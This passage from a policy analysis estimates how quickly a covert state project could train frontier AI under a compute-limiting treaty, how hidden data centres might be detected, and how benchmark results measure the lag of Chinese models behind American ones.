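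That measure covers only the initial training on text. Developers now do much more training after that, for example on problems whose answers a computer can check, and this can greatly improve a model's scores for little extra compute. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the efficiency gain at about sixfold a year, using more recent models and a scale that combines many benchmarks. The same month, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave a preliminary estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold, a range whose middle is about 30. He looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and tracked which had reached each score with the least compute so far.

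Scher's figure describes catching up with a level that someone else has already reached. It can include gains from distillation, published methods and training aimed at the tests. Training aimed at the tests makes a model look more efficient than it is. But an analyst estimating when a follower could match an existing American model should still take the higher rates seriously, because the follower can copy. A rate nearer to three or six seems more likely for a capability that nobody has yet reached, because there is nothing to copy.

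A rate drawn from open research also may not apply to a secret project. The project gets outsiders' discoveries only if the outsiders publish them or its spies obtain them. Otherwise, it has to make its own.

### What the formula omits

The most serious gap is in knowing how many FLOP a capability requires. An analyst can estimate how many FLOP it took to train existing models, but for a capability no model has, she can only extrapolate. If the true requirement is 10²⁹ instead of 10²⁸, the time rises from 19 months to almost 16 years with today's methods. Efficiency gains reduce the effect of the error, but even for g = 3 the minimum rises from 17 months to three and a half years.

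The requirement could also be far too high. By one common but very uncertain guess, a human brain does about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Over 25 years that comes to 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which the rival's 500,000 chips could perform in a little over an hour. Nobody knows how to train a machine that efficiently, but the brain is evidence that if AI has a physical minimum like the one for bomb material, it may be far below what developers use now.

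More training compute is only one way to improve performance. A model that works on a problem for longer, or tries many solutions and picks the best, can sometimes match a model trained with more compute. A rival that can run more inference may therefore need less training compute to reach the same capability.

A shortage of data can delay a project that has enough chips. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token and works best with about 20 tokens per weight. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would train a model with about nine trillion weights on about 180 trillion tokens. If the rival can't find or generate that much useful text, adding chips will not help proportionally.

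Developers also try out many designs on a smaller scale before the final run, and some large runs fail, as DeepSeek's did on Huawei's chips. If a project keeps half its chips for experiments, the 19 months become 38. If its final run then breaks down halfway and has to start again, the total rises to 57 months. An estimate of minimum time can reasonably assume competent staff and no breakdowns, but it should include the experiments, because a project that skips them is unlikely to know what to train.

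China's actual position suggests that the formula can miss a lot. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American computing power at about 16 times China's and the lag of China's best models at about six and a half months. If an American company completed a run in three months, a rival with a sixteenth of the compute would need four years for the same run at the same efficiency. For better methods alone to close a sixteenfold gap in six and a half months, g would have to be nearly 170. National totals exaggerate the gap a Chinese company has to close, since it doesn't have to match all American companies at once. But inputs that the formula leaves out, such as distillation and published research, must explain most of why the lag is so short.

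Simple division can also make the loss of chips look less serious than it is. One example is the American rule of November 2026 on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented clusters make up a third of the compute China can use for its most advanced models, roughly 1.2 million H100s. Without them, a 10²⁸ run on all of that compute would take 121 days instead of 80. The formula gives a delay of about 40 days, while ChinaTalk's figure is six months. The formula measures the delay to a single run, but a lead depends on a long series of experiments and models, and a loss of chips slows all of them.

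### The hidden chips in AI 2040

The most ambitious public use of these ideas is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario of what it recommends governments do. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence, AI better than humans in every way. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, whereas without the deal AI systems would have completely taken over AI research in 2030. Since either government might cheat, the deal makes sense only if a covert project would need many years to make meaningful progress.

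Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, gives the main figures. The two governments find 98.5% of existing chips through the power demand of large data centres and the sales records of chip companies. A project with the other 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to set off an intelligence explosion (AI systems building ever better successors) and gain a decisive advantage.

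1.5% is a lot of chips. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so 3 million could be missing, more than the middle estimate for all the chips in China at the end of 2025. In the branch where China does try to cheat, its project has only about 500,000. According to the scenario's supplement on covert projects, if China began diverting chips a year before the deal and did it competently, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute, or 200,000 to 2.8 million chips, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. With today's methods, a 10²⁸ run would take four years on the smallest stock in that range and about three and a half months on the largest.

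A stock of 500,000 chips is plausible, since Epoch AI's middle estimate for the number smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is higher. Investigators could presumably trace some of those smuggled chips after a deal, though.

A covert project with 500,000 chips could do 10²⁸ FLOP in 19 months but would need a decade to reach the milestone, partly because the milestone is an intelligence explosion, which requires much more than a single training run. The project also competes with a legal industry that devotes about half of the 200 million chips to AI research. The project would need more than six months to do as much computing for AI research as that industry does in a day.

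The ten-year breakout time also depends on methods improving slowly. In ten years at 40% utilisation, 500,000 chips perform about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If that were the requirement and methods stood still, the project would need a decade. If methods improved threefold a year and reached the project, it would need about three years, and at thirtyfold about 16 months. The scenario's own estimate comes from a separate model, so these figures only illustrate how sensitive such a result is to g. To limit this problem, the scenario holds back algorithmic progress and has the legal industry advance mainly through more chips, because new methods, unlike chips, leak to covert projects. But its deal also makes all AI research public, so any advance that gets past the restrictions would also help the covert project.

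AI chips also wear out. If they last about five years, as some critics of the scenario believe, a covert project that couldn't replace them could do at most about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A treaty that keeps new chips from reaching hidden sites could then block such a project permanently, rather than delay it for a long time, unless methods improve.

The main technical objection is that a sudden discovery could make limits on giant data centres useless. In the discussion that followed the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that researchers will probably find and publish a learning method efficient enough to run a superhuman system on modest hardware. Another participant replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so small groups would gain little from it. He gave no evidence for the figure, but how much progress depends on scale is the right question. If most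 improvements work only on very large clusters, the relevant g for a covert project is much lower than the published rates.

The scenario gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and advancing fast enough, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might gain even from a failed project, because the deal slows America down in the meantime. This objection doesn't change the estimated chance of success, but it weakens the inference that China would not try. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* questions the political premise and describes the plan as a bit like a fairy tale, with world leaders suddenly setting their interests aside. If governments cooperate less than the scenario assumes, they will find fewer of the chips.

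Open cheating could be much faster than secret cheating. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) reports researcher Tom Davidson's criticism that the scenario accumulates "dry tinder", a huge stock of chips that rules alone keep away from dangerous research. If the deal collapsed, someone using 100 million of those chips for a 10²⁸ run could in principle finish in about three days. The same treaty could therefore have a covert breakout time of ten years and an open one of days plus the time needed to reorganise the data centres. *AI 2040* relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" to deter this. Larsen, one of the scenario's writers, suggests studying a version that limits compute more tightly and algorithms less. He also says team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

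### Limits in FLOP and limits in years

A treaty can avoid the need to forecast how long a hidden project would take by keeping everyone's compute very low. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 takes this approach. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, cap further training of an existing model at 10²³, and require monitoring of training runs above 10²². Owners would have to submit any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s to supervision.

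According to the breakout formula, sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level MIRI's treaty would ban. A group of chips small enough to escape supervision therefore could not reach the banned level quickly, though it could reach the monitored level in 18 days. The American rental rule allows a Chinese company access to roughly 760 H100s without a licence, which is enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 38 days. That rule is meant to slow down large developers, so it can allow clusters that MIRI's treaty could not.

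The ceiling of 10²⁴ is 500 times smaller than the 29-day run at the start of this section. Better methods would use up that margin in less than six years if g = 3, and in less than two if g = 30. MIRI's draft therefore also prohibits research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. A more efficient training method could do both, since it would let people build dangerous systems with fewer chips. The prohibition is probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce, because a researcher can work on an idea without owning anything an inspector could count.

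Other advocates of a pause would express the limit as a length of time, as the negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal did. A September 2026 proposal would cap models at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach a gravely dangerous model. The proposal counts a model as dangerous if it can carry on AI research without people or enable attacks with biological weapons. A model that is harmless in itself could still exceed the limit if it would let someone who broke the rules build a dangerous one too quickly.

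Under the proposal, the estimated breakout time should be two to three years because the estimate could be badly wrong, and the aim is a true figure of at least one year, which would give governments time to react. A three-year estimate could be three times too long and still meet that aim. If someone leaked a more efficient method, the supervising authority could lower the permitted capability or allow each owner fewer chips. A stronger permitted model with a smaller allowance of chips might give the same breakout time as a weaker model with a larger allowance.

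The advocate of this limit believes the leading companies are only one to two years from fully automating AI research. If so, the most capable existing models already break the limit, and their owners would have to destroy the weights. But anyone cheating could still start from the best model whose weights are already public, and by the proposal's own estimate such models are only six to eight months behind the leaders. A hidden project would also have far fewer chips, so the industry's pace does not directly give its breakout time.

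To use a limit of this kind, inspectors would need to know how many chips they could safely miss. The table gives the largest hidden stock that could not finish a 10²⁸ run within two or three years, at 40% utilisation.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 396,000 chips | 264,000 chips |
| 3 | 263,000 chips | 88,000 chips |
| 6 | 107,000 chips | 18,000 chips |
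| 30 | 8,100 chips | 270 chips |

If AI methods stay fixed, inspectors can miss hundreds of thousands of chips and still have two years before a breakout. If methods improve thirtyfold a year, inspectors have to find almost every chip, and a three-year limit becomes practically impossible to verify. The treaty would therefore have to slow down AI research as well as require chip counts.

### AI that speeds up AI research

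The September proposal also contains the best argument against treating AI like uranium. An AI model can write code, analyse experiments and suggest improvements for its successor, whereas enriched uranium does not help anyone build or run centrifuges. AI progress could therefore speed up near the danger level, leaving less warning than steady progress would.

The AI that a project produces may change the speed of its further work by an unknown amount, whereas centrifuges run at the same speed whatever they have produced. Enrichment also gets easier towards the end, but not because the centrifuges run faster.

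AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, shows how to include this in an estimate. For each step between two milestones, it estimates how long the software research would take people alone and how much AI speeds up that research at the start and end of the step. It then calculates the calendar time, with the speed-up changing in between. Suppose people alone would need 24 months, and AI makes research twice as fast at first and ten times as fast by the end. If the speed-up grows by a constant percentage for each unit of progress, the step takes about six months, with about four for the first half of the research and less than two for the second. An inspector who discovered the project halfway through the research and assumed it would continue at its past pace would expect the rest to take more than twice as long as it actually would.

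In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. They write that AI already surpasses people in many parts of software development and cybersecurity, and that its capabilities double every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. But they consider it less clear how much automating research would accelerate AI's capabilities. The doubling times leave this uncertain, because chips and spending grew over the same period, and people could have produced much of the gain without help from AI.

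According to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Their concern deserves some weight because they can see internal tools that outsiders cannot, but their letter doesn't measure how much AI is speeding up research. The AI Futures Project expects companies to build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years, a range consistent with either a strong or a rather weak feedback loop between AI and AI research.

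One reason to expect a weaker loop is that some steps in research do not get faster when others do. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI eliminates that work, the whole job goes only twice as fast. Experiments take chips and time, and an AI system that quickly generates new training methods still has to test them. This bottleneck also supports the AI Futures Project's claim that a covert project would be slow. If AI researchers could make large advances with few experiments, a project with 500,000 chips might need far less than a decade.

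The effect on the 10²⁸ example depends on the same question. If AI doubles the speed at which methods improve, a threefold annual gain becomes ninefold, and the shortest time falls from 17 months to about 12. If it makes research ten times as fast, the time falls to about four months. But these results assume that the extra research uses none of the project's computing power. AI researchers and their experiments would run on the same 500,000 chips as the final training run. If they took up half of the chips, they would have to raise the annual gain from threefold to about seven and a half times just to bring the shortest time back to 17 months.

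## Detecting hidden data centres and training projects

A breakout estimate covers only the chips and projects that an analyst knows about. The AI Futures Project thinks governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, Astral Codex Ten reports. Whether they could depends on what evidence a large AI project leaves and who is looking for it.

### Electricity and heat

A site with 100,000 H100s needs an estimated 150 MW of electricity, enough to supply roughly 125,000 American homes. Each chip has a rated power of 700 watts, and the servers also contain other processors, memory and network equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for sizing data centres multiplies chip power by 1.74 to allow for this equipment when it has no better figure. That gives 122 MW for the computers. Cooling and power losses add 20–40%, for a total of 146–171 MW. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server can draw up to 10.2 kW,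 and using that figure raises the total to 174–203 MW. The 150 MW estimate is therefore reasonable, but near the low end.

The power needed for a given computing capacity also depends heavily on the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for its computers, or 119 MW per 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch expects newer chips to reduce this to 44 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, on the site in Inner Mongolia, implies 210 MW per 100,000 today and about 365 MW for a building due to open there in February 2028. A Chinese project using Huawei's chips would therefore be much more conspicuous than one with the same computing capacity in the newest American-designed chips.

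A centrifuge hall uses far less power than the data centre. Commercial centrifuge plants need roughly 50 kWh per SWU. Even if Iran's IR-1 centrifuges needed four times as much, the 5,060 machines that the 2015 deal allowed would draw only about 100 kW, less than a thousandth of the data centre's load. The 300 or so machines that could turn uranium enriched to 60% into one bomb's worth of material within three months would draw about 6 kW, as much as five American homes.

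### What satellites show

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says the massive chillers are hard to hide. Epoch's analysts look for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They then count and measure the fans, and use data on hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much power the computers inside can draw.

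Satellite pictures show crews clearing land at Horinger in October 2023. Epoch AI inferred that the first building was running by June 2025 from blurs of colour over the cooling fans, a sign that they were turning. Two more buildings had started by August 2026, bringing the site to 81,000 H100-equivalents. An observer who noticed the cleared land had about 20 months' warning before the first chips ran. Epoch's *AI data centers* gives a similar figure for the largest sites, under two years from empty land to operation. A breakout estimate for a new site includes this construction time as well as the training time.

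Epoch's power estimates have fallen between 77% and 118% of the reference values available for comparison. That range probably overstates the method's accuracy, because Epoch adjusted its model using the same reference data. Epoch expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Errors can also be larger than either range. Epoch once estimated a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at 1.5 GW, an unrealistic figure for its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

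Converting a power estimate into computing capacity adds another error. At Horinger's efficiency, 170 MW supports 81,000 H100-equivalents, but at Google Omaha's it would support about 143,000. An analyst who knew the exact power but guessed the wrong chips could therefore be wrong by almost a factor of two. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts that satellite images cannot show the chips, but defends them as an independent check on construction and a rough guide to capacity. Epoch's results support both this view and Heim and Pilz's.

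An analyst cannot use these errors to estimate her chance of finding a secret site. Epoch estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. But it usually learns of a site from news, company announcements or other databases before it buys any images. Horinger, for example, began with an official ceremony. Most of the missing 54% is not secret either, because Epoch concentrates on large sites and on the United States. Smaller sites are harder to recognise because they may occupy ordinary buildings in cities, so the Federation of American Scientists limits its study to sites of at least 50–100 MW. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents of the chips Epoch expects at Omaha in 2028 would be close to that lower limit.

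### Purchases, staff and leaks

Chip makers' sales records are a limited guide to hidden data centres because chips can be smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, enough to fill three to 16 sites of the size considered here. Investigators who learn that chips are missing may still not know where they went.

A project also needs people, any of whom might talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by RAND researchers, counts the contributors that developers listed for three well-known models. OpenAI named 287 for GPT-4, not including staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computers. Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who would know something, such as data-centre builders and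 maintenance workers.

If each of 287 people had a 1% chance of exposing a project in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it would be 25%. Nobody knows what each person's chance is in a well-guarded state project, and it matters as much as the number of staff. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblowing unclear for this reason. Although a project would still need people to build its data centre, they warn that AI may reduce the number of people it needs.

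### How secret nuclear sites came to light

Secret nuclear sites give a rough base rate for how long a state can hide a large technical project.

| Site | Construction began | Outsiders learned of it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran | About 2000 | August 2002 | An Iranian exile group announced it |
| Fordow, Iran | About 2006 | September 2009 | Western intelligence found it, and Iran declared it days before they announced it |
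| Al-Kibar, Syria | About 2001 | 2007 | Israel obtained photographs from inside |
| Centrifuge hall at Yongbyon, North Korea | 2009 | November 2010 | North Korea showed it to Siegfried Hecker |

Outsiders exposed Natanz, Fordow and al-Kibar before any of them began operating. Iran first fed uranium into centrifuges at Natanz in June 2003, and Fordow began enriching more than two years after its exposure. In September 2007 Israel bombed the building at al-Kibar in Syria, which the IAEA later judged very likely to be a reactor. The American government published its evidence the following April.

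Human sources and intelligence agencies made most of the discoveries, and satellite images mainly helped to confirm their reports. Mauricio Baker similarly wrote in a 2023 study of nuclear verification that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies, and the 2025 paper repeats this point. Satellites had photographed the building at Yongbyon that housed the centrifuges, but outside analysts did not know what was in it until the North Koreans let visitors inside.

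The four sites stayed hidden for a combined 12.5 years or so, counted from the start of construction, and outsiders exposed three of them, or roughly one for every four years of hiding. A new site facing the same constant risk would have a 62% chance of staying hidden for two years. With only three exposures, however, the data are statistically consistent with any chance between about 29% and 88%.

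The sample is also biased because it cannot include sites that nobody has found. If three such sites had each stayed hidden for ten years, the 62% would become 87%. The dates in the table create a bias in the other direction, because they are mostly dates of public exposure and intelligence agencies may have known earlier. American officials said they had followed Fordow for years. A government analyst could reasonably use these cases to reject both "they would certainly be caught" and "we would never know", but should not use them to put a precise probability in a breakout estimate.

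Applying the rate to AI requires a further judgment, because a data centre is much easier to see than a centrifuge hall but also much easier to explain. Once outsiders had identified Natanz as an enrichment plant, Iran had to account for it. A rival can truthfully describe a 150 MW facility as a data centre, and many companies are building larger ones.

### What is running inside

The main unsolved problem in detecting AI projects is determining what an owner is training in a data centre once inspectors have found it. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but chips look the same whatever they have run. A site's pattern of power use can help distinguish training from serving customers, but Baker and colleagues think it is too coarse to show whether a particular kind of training breaks a rule.

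Under one proposal, developers and data-centre owners would declare their large sites and how they use them. Inspectors would then have to check the declarations and make sure that nothing large is missing from them.

| What inspectors need to establish | Methods that need little preparation | Methods that need more development |
|---|---|---|
| Declared uses are accurate and follow the rules | Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Chips that securely log their work; trusted computers that repeat random parts of a training run |
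| Known sites have no large undeclared uses | The same, with financial audits as a supplement | Devices that record data traffic between chips; sensors that account for nearly all the computing |
| There are no large undeclared sites | The same, plus national intelligence, with satellite pictures and inspections of suspect sites as supplements | Tracking of chips from factory to destruction; servers that work only if their owner complies |

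A cheater will look for the weakest of these checks, so excellent monitoring of known sites is of little use if nobody is searching for hidden ones. Baker and colleagues believe that states could eventually verify rules on AI with considerable confidence, and they suggest a plausible answer to every form of cheating they identified. But they also expect a cheating state to be able to defeat the chip-based and sensor-based methods until researchers make substantial progress, and many of the devices do not exist yet. They published the paper without peer review, and it covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months.

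Even good sensors would leave a margin of error, which matters more the stricter the limit on training runs. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. If inspectors could account for only 90% of a site's computing, the other 10% could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs, in about three days. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP on that 10% would take nearly 80 years. The same sensors could therefore be more than adequate for enforcing a loose limit but useless for a strict one. As better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given capability, limits would have to be tightened, and the sensors would gradually become inadequate.

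States may also refuse inspectors the access they need, because an inspector who can examine a model might be able to steal it. Nuclear arms control offers some encouragement. Baker's 2023 study describes how host countries kept inspectors under constant escort, and how the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker also recommended that governments set up an incomplete inspection system early and extend its powers quickly once they had the political will. The IAEA's history supports this recommendation, because the agency already had inspectors and legal agreements in place when the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 persuaded governments to give it wider powers.

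Outside a treaty, a rival declares nothing and admits no inspectors. Of the six main approaches in the 2025 paper, only national intelligence is designed to work without the rival's cooperation. Testing the rival's public products is not enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a secret model used only inside an organisation is harder to monitor than one that customers can use. An analyst may therefore know a site's size to within a factor of two without knowing whether it is running a chatbot or training a dangerous model.

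### Training spread over many sites

Developers are getting better at training one model across several data centres, which weakens any method that relies on finding a single enormous building. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this makes inspections of suspect sites more difficult. They think chip tracking and whistleblowers would still work, because a scattered project needs just as many chips and probably more people.

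MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines the extreme case, a secret network of very small sites. MIRI found that its own draft treaty handled this poorly, and proposed adding a limit on chip memory to the existing limit on processing power. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the cost of a secret training run of the size used for leading models and require five times as many sites.

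MIRI gives three reasons to expect that a hidden network of chips would be discovered. Governments would locate most chips when the treaty began, so few would be left to hide. The network would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one, so the organisers could not be sure that nobody would report the network. The United States and China could also inspect suspect sites, and evidence at one might lead them to the others.

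The argument about technicians is the strongest, because it rests on the large number of visits. MIRI's figures for cost and sites are less certain, because they come from a simulation that extends published experiments to sizes nobody has tried. A method that trained well on far fewer chips would reduce the number of sites and visits. MIRI also wants governments to adopt the treaty whose loophole it is closing, so its conclusion that a secret network is "highly unlikely" to survive needs an independent check. All three reasons depend on a treaty that tracks chips, protects informants and admits inspectors. Without one, a government would have to find the network through its own spies, or through employees willing to talk without legal protection.

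## What public models and benchmark scores reveal about a rival

Chinese AI companies often publish the weights of their best models, and anyone with enough chips can download and test them. Outsiders have no such access to a rival's nuclear weapons. An analyst who cannot find out what a Chinese data centre is training can still examine some of the models Chinese companies have already trained.

### What a released model shows

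An analyst who has a model's weights can test it under conditions she controls. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, downloads Chinese models and runs them on its own servers. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes this process for a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The developer never sees the test questions and cannot swap in a different model.

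The weights also show how large the model is. The blogger scaling01 (2026) reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a copy fills the memory of 35 H100s, so a rival with 10,000 H100s could hold at most 285 copies.

A rival's running costs are harder to infer from its prices, because a company may sell below cost or at a large profit. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares the cost of long simulated cyberattacks at advertised prices. An attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Because DeepSeek's weights are public, an analyst can measure the chip time directly instead of relying on the advertised price.

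An analyst can sometimes estimate a public model's training compute. Alibaba's Qwen3 uses 22 billion of its 235 billion weights for each token. At six operations per active weight per token, Epoch AI's estimate of 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP corresponds to about 36 trillion tokens of training text, which she can compare with whatever the developer reports about its data. Epoch's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s could do that much computation in four weeks, so she can't use the model to tell whether China has one million chips or three million. The weights also contain no record of earlier experiments and failed runs.

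### Calculating the lag

A capability lag is how much later than the leader a rival reached a given level. Calculating it requires a common scale for models released at different times and tested on different benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch fixes the scale by assigning 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025).

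Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it has 151.6 points in Epoch AI's table from the following month. GPT-5 fell just short of that score. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, was the first model to pass it, with 153.45 points. Kimi K2.6 came out 153 days later, a lag of about five months.

Small errors in the score can change that answer noticeably. The frontier, meaning the best score to date, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, an error of three points shifts the lag by about two and a half months. The actual shift can be larger or smaller because the frontier moves in jumps.

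| Assumed score of Kimi K2.6 | First American model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 148.6 | GPT-5 (7 August 2025) or an earlier model | At least 8.4 months |
| 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) | 5.0 months |
| 154.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February 2026) | 2.4 months |

An error of three points is realistic. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, and the top is above the central score of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later. Much of the error is common to both models, so this doesn't show that they may have been equal. If Epoch has misjudged how hard a benchmark is, the scores of all the models tested on it move together. Epoch therefore recalculates the whole index many times from random samples of the test results and compares two models within each recalculation.

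The analyst can reasonably treat jumps in the frontier score in two ways. She can date the lag from the release of an actual model, which puts Kimi K2.6 five months behind. Or she can assume steady progress and draw a straight line from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro, in which case the frontier passes 151.6 in late September 2025 and the lag grows to nearly seven months.

### The measurements of 2025 and 2026

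In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were four months behind closed ones on average, but the same data support a lag of six or almost seven months under different rules. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the open model with the highest score so far and looked for the last date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. An open model passed this test if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, so a model that was probably weaker could still count as having caught up. When Epoch required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was eight points, which is almost seven months at 14 points a year.

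Epoch compared open models with closed ones, not China with the United States, but the highest-scoring open models of early 2026 in its table are all Chinese. In a separate comparison of the two countries, which includes models up to December 2025, Epoch found that Chinese models had been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

UK AISI tested only cyber skills. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from problems for technically minded novices to ones for experts with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model five months older. UK AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20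 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on this test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

UK AISI concluded from these results that the two Chinese models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the open models it had tested in 2025. However, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best cyber model when it was released. DeepSeek's lag on that test was therefore longer than the published range. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

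CAISI's early evaluations expressed the gap in benchmark scores, not months. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports a September 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gaps were largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. In CAISI's next evaluation, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking outscored GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93% to 92%, but scored 40% on a cyber test where GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

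By May 2026 CAISI was giving a lag. Its method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to each of five subject areas. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 more points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so if GPT-5.5 solves a task nine times in ten, DeepSeek would solve it about four times in ten. By comparing DeepSeek V4 Pro with older American models, CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind. Two months later, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

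In July 2026 the two institutes tested Kimi K3 together and again did not give its lag in months. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the attack once in ten attempts. On a test of attacks on the software inside the Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which the best American models did in about 20 of 41 cases. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) warns that its estimate of the model's overall cyber ability rests on that one benchmark. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on cyber skills.

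### Why the figures differ

GLM-5.2 is a convenient case because several organisations tested it within weeks of its release. The table also includes Z.ai's own claim, as quoted by CAISI, and a comparison from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which uses an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

| Basis for comparing GLM-5.2 | Nearest American model | Lag |
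|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's claim about coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Two months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| British short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| American cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| American tests in all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| British simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

Everyone measured the same model, so the spread from two months to seven comes entirely from the choice of tests and who ran them. The British and American institutes used different cyber tasks, but their results agree. This is some evidence against the suspicion, raised in The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, that CAISI has a political agenda. The suspicion is understandable, since the commerce secretary announced CAISI's 2025 results with the words "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing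 far behind". But CAISI says it committed to its 2026 benchmarks before seeing how DeepSeek V4 Pro performed.

The same model can also lead on one test and lag on another. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. A week later the two institutes found it well behind on cyberattacks. An official worried about cyberattacks learns little from web design scores, and an average of the two results may mislead her.

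Some published gaps measure differences in performance rather than time. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference at about 3%, the lowest on record. Readers can't convert that percentage into a lag unless they know how fast scores are rising, and on an easy test even a large difference in ability produces a small difference in score. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, although the same evaluation put DeepSeek's model eight months behind overall.

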